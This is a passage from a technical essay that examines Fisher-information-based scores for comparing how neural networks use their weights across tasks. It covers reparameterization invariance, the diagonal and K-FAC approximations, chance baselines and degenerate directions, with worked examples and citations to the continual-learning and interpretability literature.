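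Petzka and colleagues correct curvature differently, by multiplying it by the square of the weights. For single weights, this would mean comparing vᵢ²Fᵢ, which measures the effect of a given percentage change in a weight, instead of Fᵢ. When v₁ shrinks tenfold and F₁ grows a hundredfold, the product stays the same. This version doesn't treat all weights as equal, but it gives a weight of zero a score of zero, even if that weight keeps an irrelevant input out.

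Neither remedy works when a reparameterization mixes weights. Suppose we store the second outgoing weight as its difference from the first, giving new weights u₁ = v₁ and u₂ = v₂ − v₁. Raising u₁ raises both of the old weights, so the Fisher entry of u₁ is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for task A, and also 1 for task B, while u₂ keeps the entries of v₂. The Task2Vec cosine rises from 0.22 to 0.65, although the network still computes the same function.

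To get a comparison that any invertible linear change of weights preserves, we can use the full Fishers of both tasks and compute the eigenvalues of

(F_A + F_B)⁻¹F_A

Under a change of weights this matrix becomes J⁻¹(F_A + F_B)⁻¹F_A J, because the outer factors Jᵀ cancel. That is the form that leaves eigenvalues alone. If the sum has directions where it is zero, one leaves them out. Each eigenvalue is task A's share of the two tasks' combined sensitivity along one direction in weight space, so 1 means that only A is sensitive there and 0 that only B is. In the example the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, whichever way we write the weights:

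| | Original weights | First unit rescaled | Second weight stored as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Fisher, task A | (0.9, 0.1) | (90, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Diagonal Fisher, task B | (0.1, 0.9) | (10, 0.9) | (1, 0.9) |
| Fisher overlap, from the diagonals | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Fisher alignment, from the diagonals | 0.22 | 0.996 | 0.81 |
| Task2Vec cosine | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Relative eigenvalues | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

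If the two Fishers are proportional, all the eigenvalues are equal, though not necessarily ½, since one task's output may be more sensitive overall. Their spread therefore matters more than their level. The method is computationally demanding because it requires all n² entries of each Fisher. Like Task2Vec, it also gives a barely sensitive direction as much weight as a highly sensitive one.

This construction is a case of a general recipe. In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) argue that such inconsistencies come from leaving out a metric, a matrix G that defines how long a weight change is. Most researchers measure length by the sum of squared changes, which makes G the identity matrix and therefore easy to omit from a formula. But when the network is reparameterized, G has to change by the same rule as the Fisher.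 If G is included and transformed this way, the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H don't depend on the parameterization, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The same is true if the Fisher replaces H.

Kristiadi and colleagues also show that ignoring the metric can make a result change with the parameterization. They computed a standard score for choosing between models, then rewrote the same network with WeightNorm, a common technique that stores a weight vector as a length and a direction. The score moved from −212.7 to −227.1, although the part that measures fit to the data stayed at −143.4.

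The recipe works with any metric, so it doesn't determine which one to use. One could keep ordinary Fisher overlap by choosing the identity as the metric for the original weights. In the rescaled network the metric would then be diag(100, 1), and dividing by it would bring the overlap back to 0.6. But someone who received only the rescaled network wouldn't know that its weights were not the originals. Taking G = F_A + F_B avoids this problem because the metric is computed from the two tasks' Fisher matrices.

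### An invariant measure in practice

An invariant measure can lose its exact invariance when it is approximated. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (June 2026), Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta measured sharpness using the Fisher as the metric. Their measure is the trace of F⁻¹H, which in theory no reparameterization can change, but in practice they kept only the diagonals of both matrices. When they rescaled a network's layers without changing its function, ordinary sharpness rose dramatically. The Fisher-based measure was much more stable, but it still changed.

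Ahmed and colleagues blame the diagonal estimate, which they say doesn't transform as the true Fisher does. That explanation seems doubtful for this experiment. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a diagonal Fisher does transform correctly when each new weight depends on only one old weight, as in a rescaling. The Hessian and Fisher entries for each weight should then scale by the same factor, so their ratio shouldn't change.

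A likelier cause is damping, a small constant that Ahmed and colleagues add to every Fisher entry to avoid dividing by nearly zero. The constant doesn't change when the weights do. On MNIST, their Fisher-based sharpness is roughly 500 times the ordinary sharpness at all three batch sizes they tried, as would happen if they divided by nearly the same number each time. They interpret this as evidence that the Fisher is nearly uniform across weights, but heavy damping would produce the same pattern. Sampling noise in the re-estimated Fisher may also contribute.

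Relative eigenvalues would have the same weakness. If we add 0.1 to each diagonal entry of F_A + F_B in the two-unit example, the larger relative eigenvalue is 0.82 in the original network and 0.90 in the rescaled one.

### Are the trained weights arbitrary?

In *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019) call a network's specific parameterization arbitrary. A defender of the ordinary scores can reply that it isn't, because both the training method and the nonlinearity single out the weights the network actually has.

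Training depends on the parameterization because an optimiser has a built-in metric. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, plain gradient descent implicitly uses the identity matrix as its metric on the weights it trains, and Adam uses a metric based on squared gradients. Networks that compute the same function can therefore learn differently from the same data. In the rescaled network, the gradient for v₁ is ten times as large, so gradient descent takes a step ten times as large at the same learning rate. This weight multiplies an activation that is also ten times as large, so the step changes the output a hundred times as much through this weight.

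Fisher overlap's dependence on parameterization is reasonable when it is used to predict interference, because the damage that training on task A does to task B also depends on the parameterization. If the rescaling makes training on task A change v₁ much more, v₁ should get a higher score. But the rescaling doesn't change the mechanisms the tasks use, so this argument doesn't support inferring a shared mechanism from Fisher overlap.

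The argument from the nonlinearity is more directly relevant to mechanisms. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rescaling a unit by a positive factor or swapping it with another can be undone after the ReLU, but mixing the inputs of two units generally can't. Individual units are therefore part of the computation in a way that arbitrary combinations of them are not.

Researchers have disagreed about whether neurons, the hidden units in a feed-forward block, are also meaningful. Many came to believe that language models represent several unrelated concepts in each neuron. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained models that re-express a network's activations using a larger set of features, few of them active at once. More recently, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description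 as sparse autoencoders do.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

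In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

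That last figure may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token, and the smallest needed 37.9%. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has so many more.

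On balance, the neuron results make the trained units a reasonable place to look for mechanisms, but they don't justify weight-by-weight scores. One reason is that a unit may be meaningful even if its scale isn't. In the models studied by Tigges and colleagues and by Cammarata, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which passes through a nonlinearity, and a second number, which doesn't. Multiplying the second number by 10 and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, just as in the ReLU example. Training may still settle on a particular scale. For instance, weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which for a given ReLU unit is smallest when its incoming and outgoing weights are equally large overall. But the penalty produces that balance, so it isn't evidence of the unit's role in either task.

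The other reason is that a feed-forward weight in a transformer joins a neuron to a coordinate of the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. No nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of the stream separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack many features into nearly perpendicular directions of the residual stream, but not into neurons. If so, a single coordinate of the stream, and hence a single weight, probably has no meaning of its own.

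Attention heads allow even more freedom. A head uses one matrix to compute a list of numbers at each position in the text, takes weighted averages of these lists across positions, and uses a second matrix to produce its output. Because averaging is the only step between the two matrices, multiplying the lists by any invertible matrix M and folding M⁻¹ into the second matrix leaves the head's function unchanged. Weights can therefore be mixed in real language models, and the head's diagonal Fisher changes with M.

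The sensible response is to score whole neurons. For each task, one could sum the Fisher entries over a neuron's outgoing weights and divide by the two tasks' combined total for that neuron, much as Achille and colleagues did with image filters. Rescaling a neuron or rotating the residual stream would not change the neuron's score. But this method only works for parts of the network that have neurons.

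### Why invariance is not enough

A score can't be measuring the mechanism if it changes while the mechanism stays the same. Even a score that is invariant to reparameterization can be unrelated to how the network computes.

Liang and colleagues define a Fisher-Rao norm that multiplies the Fisher on both sides by the weights, giving θᵀFθ (they also allow other distributions of answers in F). For ReLU networks without bias terms, they prove that two weight settings of the same architecture get the same value whenever they compute the same function. This is because the expression reduces to a formula that contains only the network's outputs and how the loss depends on them, so two networks that reach the same outputs by entirely different algorithms would also get the same value.

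Relative eigenvalues keep more information about the weights, but they also fail on the logistic units from the previous section. OR and NOR have identical Fishers, so both eigenvalues are ½ in every parameterization, although the two tasks require opposite answers on every input. For the network with two copies of the OR unit, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in every parameterization, which indicates complete separation even though both tasks use the same algorithm. Changing the parameterization therefore can't remove these counterexamples.

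Even a neuron with an interpretable function may reveal little about how two tasks are related. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" to the output in two unrelated cases: when a question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The two facts share a step that produces the name, but the neuron's outgoing weights can't show, in any coordinate system, how the model gets from each question to that step.

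## The diagonal approximation and overlap by chance

Most published overlap scores use only the diagonal of the Fisher, mainly to save memory and computation. For a network with a billion weights, the full matrix would take up about four million terabytes at four bytes per entry, while the diagonal would take up four gigabytes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the diagonal to keep the running time proportional to the number of weights and the number of training examples.

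Limited compute is a weaker reason to use the diagonal approximation when the aim is only to compare two tasks, because the scores depend on the Fishers only through inner products between gradients. Suppose we sample 1,000 gradients for each task and put every inner product gᵢᵀg′ⱼ in a 1,000-by-1,000 table. The full Fisher overlap of the two samples is the sum of the table's singular values, divided by √(Σ‖gᵢ‖² Σ‖g′ⱼ‖²), so we can calculate it without building a matrix with n² entries. Sweeney uses the same kind of structure to estimate Fisher alignment for the final layer of a language model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and needs only a 16-kilobyte summary of each task.

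### A sum and a difference

A network with two weights is enough to show what the diagonal discards. Its output is

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

plus Gaussian noise of variance one, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two hidden units. In task A the two units always agree: both are 1 or both are −1, equally often. In task B they always disagree. The Fisher is the average of hhᵀ, which gives

F_A = [1 1; 1 1] and F_B = [1 −1; −1 1]

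with a semicolon between rows. Both diagonals are (1, 1), so the diagonal overlap is 1. But the product of the two full matrices is zero, and so are the full Fisher overlap and the full Fisher alignment.

The full matrices correctly predict how a weight change during training affects each task. If w₁ rises by 0.1 and w₂ falls by 0.1, the output for task A doesn't change, while the output for task B moves by 0.2, which gives a KL divergence of 0.02. The diagonal approximation predicts a divergence of 0.01 for both tasks. Task A depends only on w₁ + w₂ and task B only on w₁ − w₂, so any behaviour on one task is compatible with any behaviour on the other. If we store the network as this sum and this difference, the diagonals become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the diagonal overlap falls to 0, the same as the full-matrix overlap.

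Equal diagonal entries correctly suggest that deleting w₁ alone changes the output by the same amount on both tasks, which is the size of w₁. The diagonal fails for coordinated changes to several weights, the kind that training makes.

Dropping off-diagonal entries can raise the Fisher overlap but never lower it. This follows from a standard theorem about fidelity, a measure physicists use to compare quantum states, which has the same formula as Fisher overlap. The full overlap is the lowest diagonal overlap that any rotation of the weights can produce. A low diagonal overlap is therefore good evidence that the full overlap is also low, but if the diagonal overlap is high, the full overlap could be anywhere between 0 and the reported value.

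Fisher alignment has no such guarantee. If every gradient for one task is (1, 0.5) and every gradient for the other is (0.5, 1), the full alignment is 0.64 and the diagonal alignment is 0.47.

### How much overlap chance produces

The sum-and-difference example may look contrived, but large networks can produce a high diagonal overlap with no arrangement at all. Suppose that each task's diagonal comes from a single gradient whose n entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and that the two gradients have nothing to do with each other. With xᵢ and zᵢ as their entries, the diagonal overlap is

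Σ|xᵢ||zᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ² Σzᵢ²)

The absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable averages √(2/π). In a large network, the average of |xᵢ||zᵢ| approaches the square of that value, 2/π, and the averages under the root approach 1. The expected overlap for two tasks with unrelated gradients is therefore 2/π, or about 0.64.

Averaging more gradients makes the problem worse, because it evens out the entries. With k gradients per task, the overlap is roughly 1 − 1/(2k) once k is more than a few. The other two scores rise in the same way when researchers compute them from diagonals, and both approach k/(k + 2):

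| Gradients averaged per task | Fisher overlap | Fisher alignment | Task2Vec cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For ten gradients per task in a network of 100,000 weights, the full Fisher overlap would be only about 0.008. But ten gradients cover only ten of 100,000 directions, so in this model two separate samples from the same task would also score about 0.008. Unlike the diagonal score, which is too high because it ignores directions, the full score is too low when the sample covers too few of them.

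Real gradients are neither Gaussian nor evenly spread over the weights, so researchers should measure the baseline in the network they are studying rather than subtract 0.95 from a published overlap. The easiest way is to shuffle one task's diagonal entries within each layer and recompute the score. Shuffling within layers keeps differences in sensitivity between layers from being mistaken for similarity between tasks.

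Shuffling can still give too low a baseline, because some weights within a layer may be highly sensitive for every task, for instance due to the rescaling discussed earlier. If a tenth of a layer's weights are a hundred times as sensitive as the rest on every task, any two tasks have an overlap near 1, but shuffling reduces it to 0.33. The tasks would then appear to share far more than expected by chance, even if they share only a set of weights with large gradients. The overlap between unrelated tasks is a better baseline, since those tasks have the same sensitive weights.

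*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* reports scores in nearly this way. Its score compares the eight leading directions of activations and of gradients in each layer, estimated from 32 examples per task. On the language model T5-base, two samples from the same task usually gave very similar directions, which provides a ceiling for the score. Identical or related tasks mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9, and unrelated ones mostly below 0.6. Two random sets of eight directions in 768 dimensions, the model's width, would score about 0.01. A score of 0.5 would therefore be far above chance, but the method treats anything below 0.65 as a sign of a new task.

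*Fuse to Forget* instead takes pairs of networks that learned the same original task but different shortcuts, or misleading cues in the training data. It measures each pair's overlap on the shortcuts and uses that overlap as a reference for the pair's overlap on the original task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured Fisher overlap between two versions of MNIST that differed in only a few pixels, which shows how high it gets for nearly identical tasks. Their claim that both tasks reuse the late layers also needs a baseline for tasks with little reason to share them. A second task with different images and unrelated labels could have provided one. The low overlap in the early layers also has a simpler explanation than separate capacity. The diagonal Fisher entry for a first-layer weight includes the square of its input pixel, so it is zero if that pixel is always black. Shuffling nearly the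 whole image moves the black border pixels to new positions, which changes the first-layer diagonal entries.

### Keeping blocks of the matrix

Other approximations keep some of the interactions between weights. A block-diagonal Fisher, for example, keeps every interaction within a group of weights, usually a layer, and drops those between groups. It handles the sum-and-difference example exactly, since both weights are in the same layer. Its Fisher overlap lies between the full and diagonal values, by the same theorem as before.

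A layer-wise approximation can still miss large interactions between layers. In a chain of two single-unit layers with output vux and both weights equal to 1, raising u and lowering v by the same small amount leaves the output almost unchanged. The off-diagonal entry for u and v represents this interaction, but a layer-wise approximation drops it because the weights are in different layers. For Fisher alignment, Sweeney splits the full score exactly into a weighted sum of a within-block part and a between-block part, so researchers can check how much the block approximation leaves out.

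Blocks are also expensive. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block has 10¹² entries. The standard remedy is K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced to speed up training. K-FAC takes the two factors of a layer's gradient, the incoming activations a and the returning errors e, and averages them separately:

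layer's block ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[eeᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, the matrix that contains every product of an entry from the first matrix with an entry from the second. For the layer above, the two factors have a million entries each, so K-FAC needs about twice as much storage as the diagonal.

The K-FAC approximation is exact when products of activations are statistically independent of products of errors. Martens and Grosse call it a major approximation that probably never becomes exact under realistic assumptions, though it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher in a small digit classifier. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) explains that K-FAC preserves the separate averages of these two products but discards how activations and errors vary together, which distorts the curvature it assigns to each direction.

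For comparing tasks, this loss can be worse than the loss from the diagonal. Suppose four weights connect two hidden units to two outputs. On each input, exactly one unit is on and the task scores exactly one output. Task A scores the first output when the first unit is on and the second output when the second unit is on. Task B does the reverse. Task A is therefore sensitive only to the two weights that connect each unit to the output with the same number, and task B only to the other two, so the diagonal overlap is correctly 0. But if each unit is on half the time, each output is also scored half the time in both tasks, so the K-FAC factors are identical and their overlap is 1.

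Similarly, Sweeney found that on the image classifier ViT-B/16, a score that treats activations and errors as separable was negatively correlated with the exact Fisher alignment of the final layer.

Several refinements restore part of what K-FAC loses. *ONG* (2025) uses a variant called EKFAC, which takes a diagonal along the axes defined by the two K-FAC factors rather than along the raw weights. In the sum-and-difference example, those axes are the sum and the difference. The axes can differ between tasks, so comparing two approximations requires converting both back to common coordinates. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026), which aims at compressing language models with billions of weights, sums several Kronecker products and then replaces the diagonal of the result with the exact diagonal. That replacement significantly improved the approximation.

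K-FAC's success in training also gives little support to overlap scores, because an optimiser needs the inverse of the Fisher, whereas overlap scores compare the Fisher itself. Martens and Grosse justify dropping the between-layer blocks only for the inverse. Its entries reflect how much one weight's gradient helps to predict another's once all the other gradients are known, and the most helpful gradients usually come from the same layer. In their test network, the inverse was nearly block-diagonal, but the block-diagonal version of the Fisher itself was a "rather poor approximation".

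### When the diagonal is good enough

The best argument for the diagonal approximation is its record in protecting old tasks, which is what Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose it for. In their noise test on Breakout, random changes to the weights did less harm when they were smaller for weights with larger diagonal Fisher values than when they were the same size for all weights. The diagonal entries therefore carry information about which weights matter.

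In *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, Hiratani (2024) reports that how much the missing interactions matter depends on how the tasks are related. He analysed a linear network that learns two tasks in turn. A few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the correct outputs, and he varied the similarity of the tasks' input features separately from that of their readouts, the mappings from hidden variables to outputs. Without any protection, tasks with unrelated features barely disturbed each other, but when the features were identical and the readouts unrelated, learning the second task left the error on the first twice as high as before any training.

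Adding a penalty based on the exact Fisher gave nearly perfect retention unless the two tasks had virtually the same features. The penalty didn't reduce what the second task gained from the first, and its strength hardly mattered. The first task's inputs occupy only a few directions, so the exact Fisher is zero in all the others, and the penalty leaves those free to change for the second task. The Fisher's diagonal is positive almost everywhere, because nearly every input coordinate varies a little. A diagonal penalty therefore resists changes in directions that the first task never uses, and Hiratani found it much less robust to task similarity and penalty strength.

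The gap was smaller in a nonlinear network on a version of permuted MNIST, where the diagonal penalty performed much closer to a layer-wise approximation of the Fisher than to a penalty that treats all weights alike. Hiratani attributes this to sparse activity in the hidden layer, which makes many diagonal entries close to zero. The diagonal can then show which weights a task doesn't need, so diagonal overlap should be more informative in networks where each task activates few units.

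Experiments that compare the diagonal with K-FAC directly have had mixed results. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a small network on 50 permuted versions of MNIST in sequence. With K-FAC penalties, its average accuracy stayed above 90%, almost matching that of training on all the data at once. With diagonal penalties, its accuracy was clearly lower. When they split MNIST into two tasks of five digits each, K-FAC brought only a small gain.

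K-FAC averaged 85.3% accuracy on a sequence of five image datasets, compared with 83.0% for the diagonal penalty of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Almost all of the gap came from the last two datasets. The two methods were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on the first three, but the diagonal penalty reached 79.8% against K-FAC's 85.8% on the fourth and 53.3% against 58.8% on the fifth. The diagonal penalty protected old tasks about as well as K-FAC did but allowed less learning on new ones, as one would expect from a penalty that also restricts changes in directions the old tasks don't use.

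How researchers estimate the diagonal matters too. All five versions of the Fisher that van de Ven compared are diagonal, so his results concern the quality of the estimate and not the missing interactions. On MNIST split into five tasks, all five reached about 99% accuracy, against 85.4% without a penalty, but the best penalty strength differed by orders of magnitude between versions. On the harder CIFAR-10 tasks, computing the exact diagonal on 500 examples instead of all the data lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and cut total training time from 972 to 668 seconds. The empirical Fisher on all the data was slower than the 500-example version, at 817 seconds, and less accurate.

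Van de Ven recommends reporting the method used to compute the Fisher and, when computing power is limited, using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. This advice also suits overlap scores. In the Gaussian model above, sampling noise from 500 gradients per task would lower the overlap of two identical diagonals by only about 0.001.

Even cruder versions of the diagonal can be useful. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) replaced the diagonal Fisher with the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps during training. They tested six uses of the diagonal, including merging models, pruning weights and preserving performance on old tasks. The substitute did about as well as the diagonal empirical Fisher, and both beat methods that used no Fisher. It also avoided a separate Fisher computation, which had taken eight and fourteen hours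 in the two slowest cases.

Those comparisons used weak baselines, such as pruning weights at random, and didn't include any version of the Fisher with interactions between weights. They are good evidence that the diagonal is a useful way to rank weights with little compute. But if the exact diagonal, the empirical diagonal and an average over thousands of old training steps all work about equally well, good performance can't confirm the fine pattern of entries that an overlap score depends on.

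*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps a single direction of the Fisher instead of the diagonal, and reports that this is more effective for image-generating diffusion models. In the sum-and-difference example, a single direction would capture each task's Fisher exactly, because each task's output depends on only one combination of the weights.

The same example shows why the diagonal approximation's error can do little harm in a penalty even when it makes a comparison between tasks misleading. Suppose the network learns task A, then trains on task B under the diagonal penalty. Task B's gradients change only w₁ − w₂, which doesn't affect task A. The penalty needlessly limits this change, but with λ = 0.1 the weights still move 95% of the way to task B's best setting. The network ends up good at both tasks, and their diagonal overlap is still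 1.

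## Degenerate directions and what zero sensitivity hides

In the sum-and-difference network, raising one weight and lowering the other leaves task A unaffected because of the inputs in that task. Other weight changes have no effect on any task. One example comes from the chain of two single-unit layers in the previous section, with output

f = uvx

plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The gradient of f with respect to (u, v) is (vx, ux), which equals (x, x) when both weights are 1. The Fisher is then

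F = E[x²] · [1 1; 1 1]

for every task, whatever its inputs. It predicts no effect for a small step along (1, −1), in which u rises and v falls by the same amount. Such a direction is degenerate: the weights can move along it without changing the output, either exactly or to second order. Here the output does change a little. With u = 1.1 and v = 0.9 the product is 0.99, which gives a KL divergence of 0.00005 at x = 1. To leave the output exactly unchanged, the weights have to follow the curve uv = 1, for example to u = 1.25 and v = 0.8. That is the rescaling described earlier.

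The diagonal Fisher gives both weights the same positive score, as if the network had two important weights, but only their product affects the output. For the step to 1.1 and 0.9, the diagonal Fisher predicts a KL divergence of 0.01, which is 200 times too high.

Any two tasks on this network have a Fisher overlap of exactly 1, with either the full matrix or the diagonal, because their Fishers differ only in scale. The overlap therefore carries no information about the tasks. Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Every ReLU unit allows one rescaling, and every attention head of dimension d allows d² independent changes of the kind described earlier. These degenerate directions come from the architecture and are the same for all tasks, so we learn nothing about the tasks by finding them in two Fishers.

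Shared degenerate directions also raise the overlap expected by chance. If two unrelated gradients point in random directions in an m-dimensional space, their expected Fisher alignment is 1/m. For a layer with 1,000 weights, that is 0.001, but if 900 of the directions are degenerate for every task, only 100 remain and the expected alignment rises to 0.01.

### Where degenerate directions come from

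In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) trace degenerate directions to three features of a network's internal structure. Their analysis covers fully connected networks, and they don't expect the list to be complete.

Degenerate directions can arise when activations depend on one another. In task A of the sum-and-difference example, h₁ = h₂ on every input, so the difference between the two hidden units' outgoing weights has no effect. If the two units fed 100 units instead of one, the same dependence would create 100 degenerate directions, one for each receiving unit.

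The gradients backpropagated to a layer can also be linearly dependent. Suppose two units affect the output only through their sum. As long as both are active, changing the weights to raise one and lower the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. This gives one degenerate direction for each unit in the layer below. Some of these directions are degenerate only to second order, so a larger step along them can still change the output.

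Finally, when two ReLU units are on for exactly the same inputs, they act like a small linear layer with a shared switch. We can then mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, as long as no mixing coefficient is negative. A block of k such units allows up to k² independent changes, of which k are the ordinary rescalings. Attention heads that attend to the same positions on every input allow similar mixing.

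In real networks these dependences are rarely exact, so Bushnaq and colleagues also calculate how far the weights can move when a dependence is approximate. The smaller the leftover variation in the activations, the further the weights can move for a given rise in the loss.

Unlike the rescaling, these dependences can differ between tasks, since they hold only for a given set of inputs. Task A leaves the difference between the weights free, while task B leaves their sum free. But even when two tasks leave the same direction free, this is weak evidence of a common mechanism. In a digit classifier with 100 units in its first layer, every pixel that is always black in both tasks contributes 100 shared degenerate directions, which show only that neither task uses that pixel.

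These directions also may not stay free on new inputs. If a pixel that was always black in training lights up, its weights start to affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay limits this effect, because it pushes weights toward zero when they have no effect on the training data.

### Important weights with little or no Fisher

A weight can have a Fisher entry of zero and still matter. One way is for it to belong to a backup. Suppose a network computes

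y = max(a, b)

with a = 1.0x and b = 0.9x, for positive x. As long as a is larger, small changes to the weight in b don't affect y, so its Fisher entry is exactly zero. If someone deletes a, however, the output falls only to 0.9x, and b produces all of it. Now suppose two tasks have separate main parts but the same backup. Their Fisher overlap is 0, although they share a part that would take over in either task.

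The Fisher can also be zero when a weight acts only through its square. A one-unit network with the same weight w on its input and output computes w²x. The gradient with respect to w is 2wx, so the Fisher is zero at w = 0. At x = 1, moving the weight from 0 to w gives a KL divergence of ½w⁴, which is 0.00005 for a change of 0.1 but 0.5 for a change of 1. An elastic penalty built from the Fisher would leave this weight unprotected, and later training could move it far enough to damage the task. A similar problem occurs in the chain f = uvx when u and v are both zero. The whole Fisher matrix is zero and changing either weight alone does nothing, but changing both together changes the output.

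High confidence is a third way to get low Fisher sensitivity, and probably the most common in trained classifiers. The logistic OR gate used earlier multiplies its weighted sum by a gain of 4. Raising the gain to 20 doesn't change the truth table, but it moves the output probabilities much closer to 0 and 1. The probability of wrongly outputting 1 when both inputs are off falls from 0.12 to 0.00005. The Fisher entry for each weight falls from 0.430 to 0.0045, about 1% of its former value.

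The weights are at least as important at the higher gain as at the lower one. In both gates, the output for "first input on, second off" flips when w₁ drops below 0.5. Deleting w₁ causes a KL divergence of 1.5 on that input at the lower gain and 10 at the higher one. The effect of deletion therefore grows more than sixfold, while the Fisher entry shrinks about a hundredfold.

Dividing by the trace doesn't correct for this when some parts of a network are more confident than others. Suppose there are two tasks, and half of each task's inputs go through a shared OR gate with a gain of 20, while the other half go through a private OR gate with a gain of 4. The shared gate accounts for about 1% of each task's total Fisher, so the overlap is 0.01. If all three gates had a gain of 4, the overlap would be 0.5.

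### Which inputs dominate the score

Achille and colleagues recognise this effect in Task2Vec and consider it useful. The Fisher shrinks toward zero when a classifier is very confident, so its size indicates how difficult the task is. In their experiments it correlated with test error. Inputs near the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided, contribute most because p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½.

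The imbalance can be large. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs have p = 0.5, the other 990 have p = 0.999, and the logit is equally sensitive to the weights on all of them. The 10 inputs with p = 0.5 then contribute 72% of the Fisher. Focusing on hard cases may well make sense when choosing a pretrained network, but a comparison of mechanisms would mostly reflect how the network handles those 10 inputs, and it may handle the other 990 differently.

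Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that the same effect causes forgetting under the elastic penalty. When the importance of the final layer's weights is computed with dataset labels, it vanishes for every class if the network is confidently correct, so the weights that produce the correct answer get almost no protection. An older method, Memory Aware Synapses, avoids this by measuring the sensitivity of the raw logits instead. But it assigns too much importance to classes with large negative logits, whose probabilities stay near zero even if those logits change.

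To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of all logits while computing the importance scores. With two classes, this replaces the factor (1 − p)² with p², where p is the probability of the right answer. At p = 0.99, the factor rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. They report that this substantially reduces forgetting compared with the original penalty. However, the new scores no longer approximate the effect of small weight changes on the output, so a high overlap between two tasks' scores would need a separate interpretation. The new scores also give little weight to inputs the network misclassifies.

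### Noise where the Fisher predicts no effect

In the Breakout test described earlier, noise in the null space, where the diagonal Fisher predicts no effect on the output, did as much harm as noise scaled down where the Fisher was larger. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern for every game the network had learned, and suspected that the main limitation of their method was their overconfidence that some weights were unimportant. That overconfidence might explain why a network trained on ten games in sequence didn't match ten separate networks.

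The experiment doesn't identify the cause. If the diagonal entries were exactly zero, missing interactions between weights can't be responsible, because a zero on the diagonal of a Fisher forces the rest of its row and column to be zero. If the entries were only small, many small effects could have added up. The noise may also have been large enough to activate backups or to make higher-order effects matter, or the disturbed network may have reached game positions that were rare in the data used for the Fisher. Kirkpatrick and colleagues attribute the problem to relying on a single setting of the weights, and suggest improving the estimate with Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over weights.

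### Counting effective weights

The local learning coefficient, λ, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and uses the volume of a region instead of curvature at a point. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. A weight with ordinary quadratic curvature adds ½ to λ, and a weight with no effect adds nothing, so 2λ acts as a count of effective weights.

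For the examples above, we can take the loss to be the divergence from the trained network's output and work out the count exactly:

| Example | Weights counted | Rank of the Fisher | Effective weights, 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| uvx at u = v = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| uvx at u = v = 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| w²x at w = 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| OR gate, gain 4 or 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight in the backup b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rank of the Fisher is the number of independent directions in which it isn't zero. The learning coefficient improves on the rank for the product and the square, and unlike the size of the Fisher entries, it doesn't depend on the gain. But it doesn't detect the backup, because small changes to b have no effect of any order.

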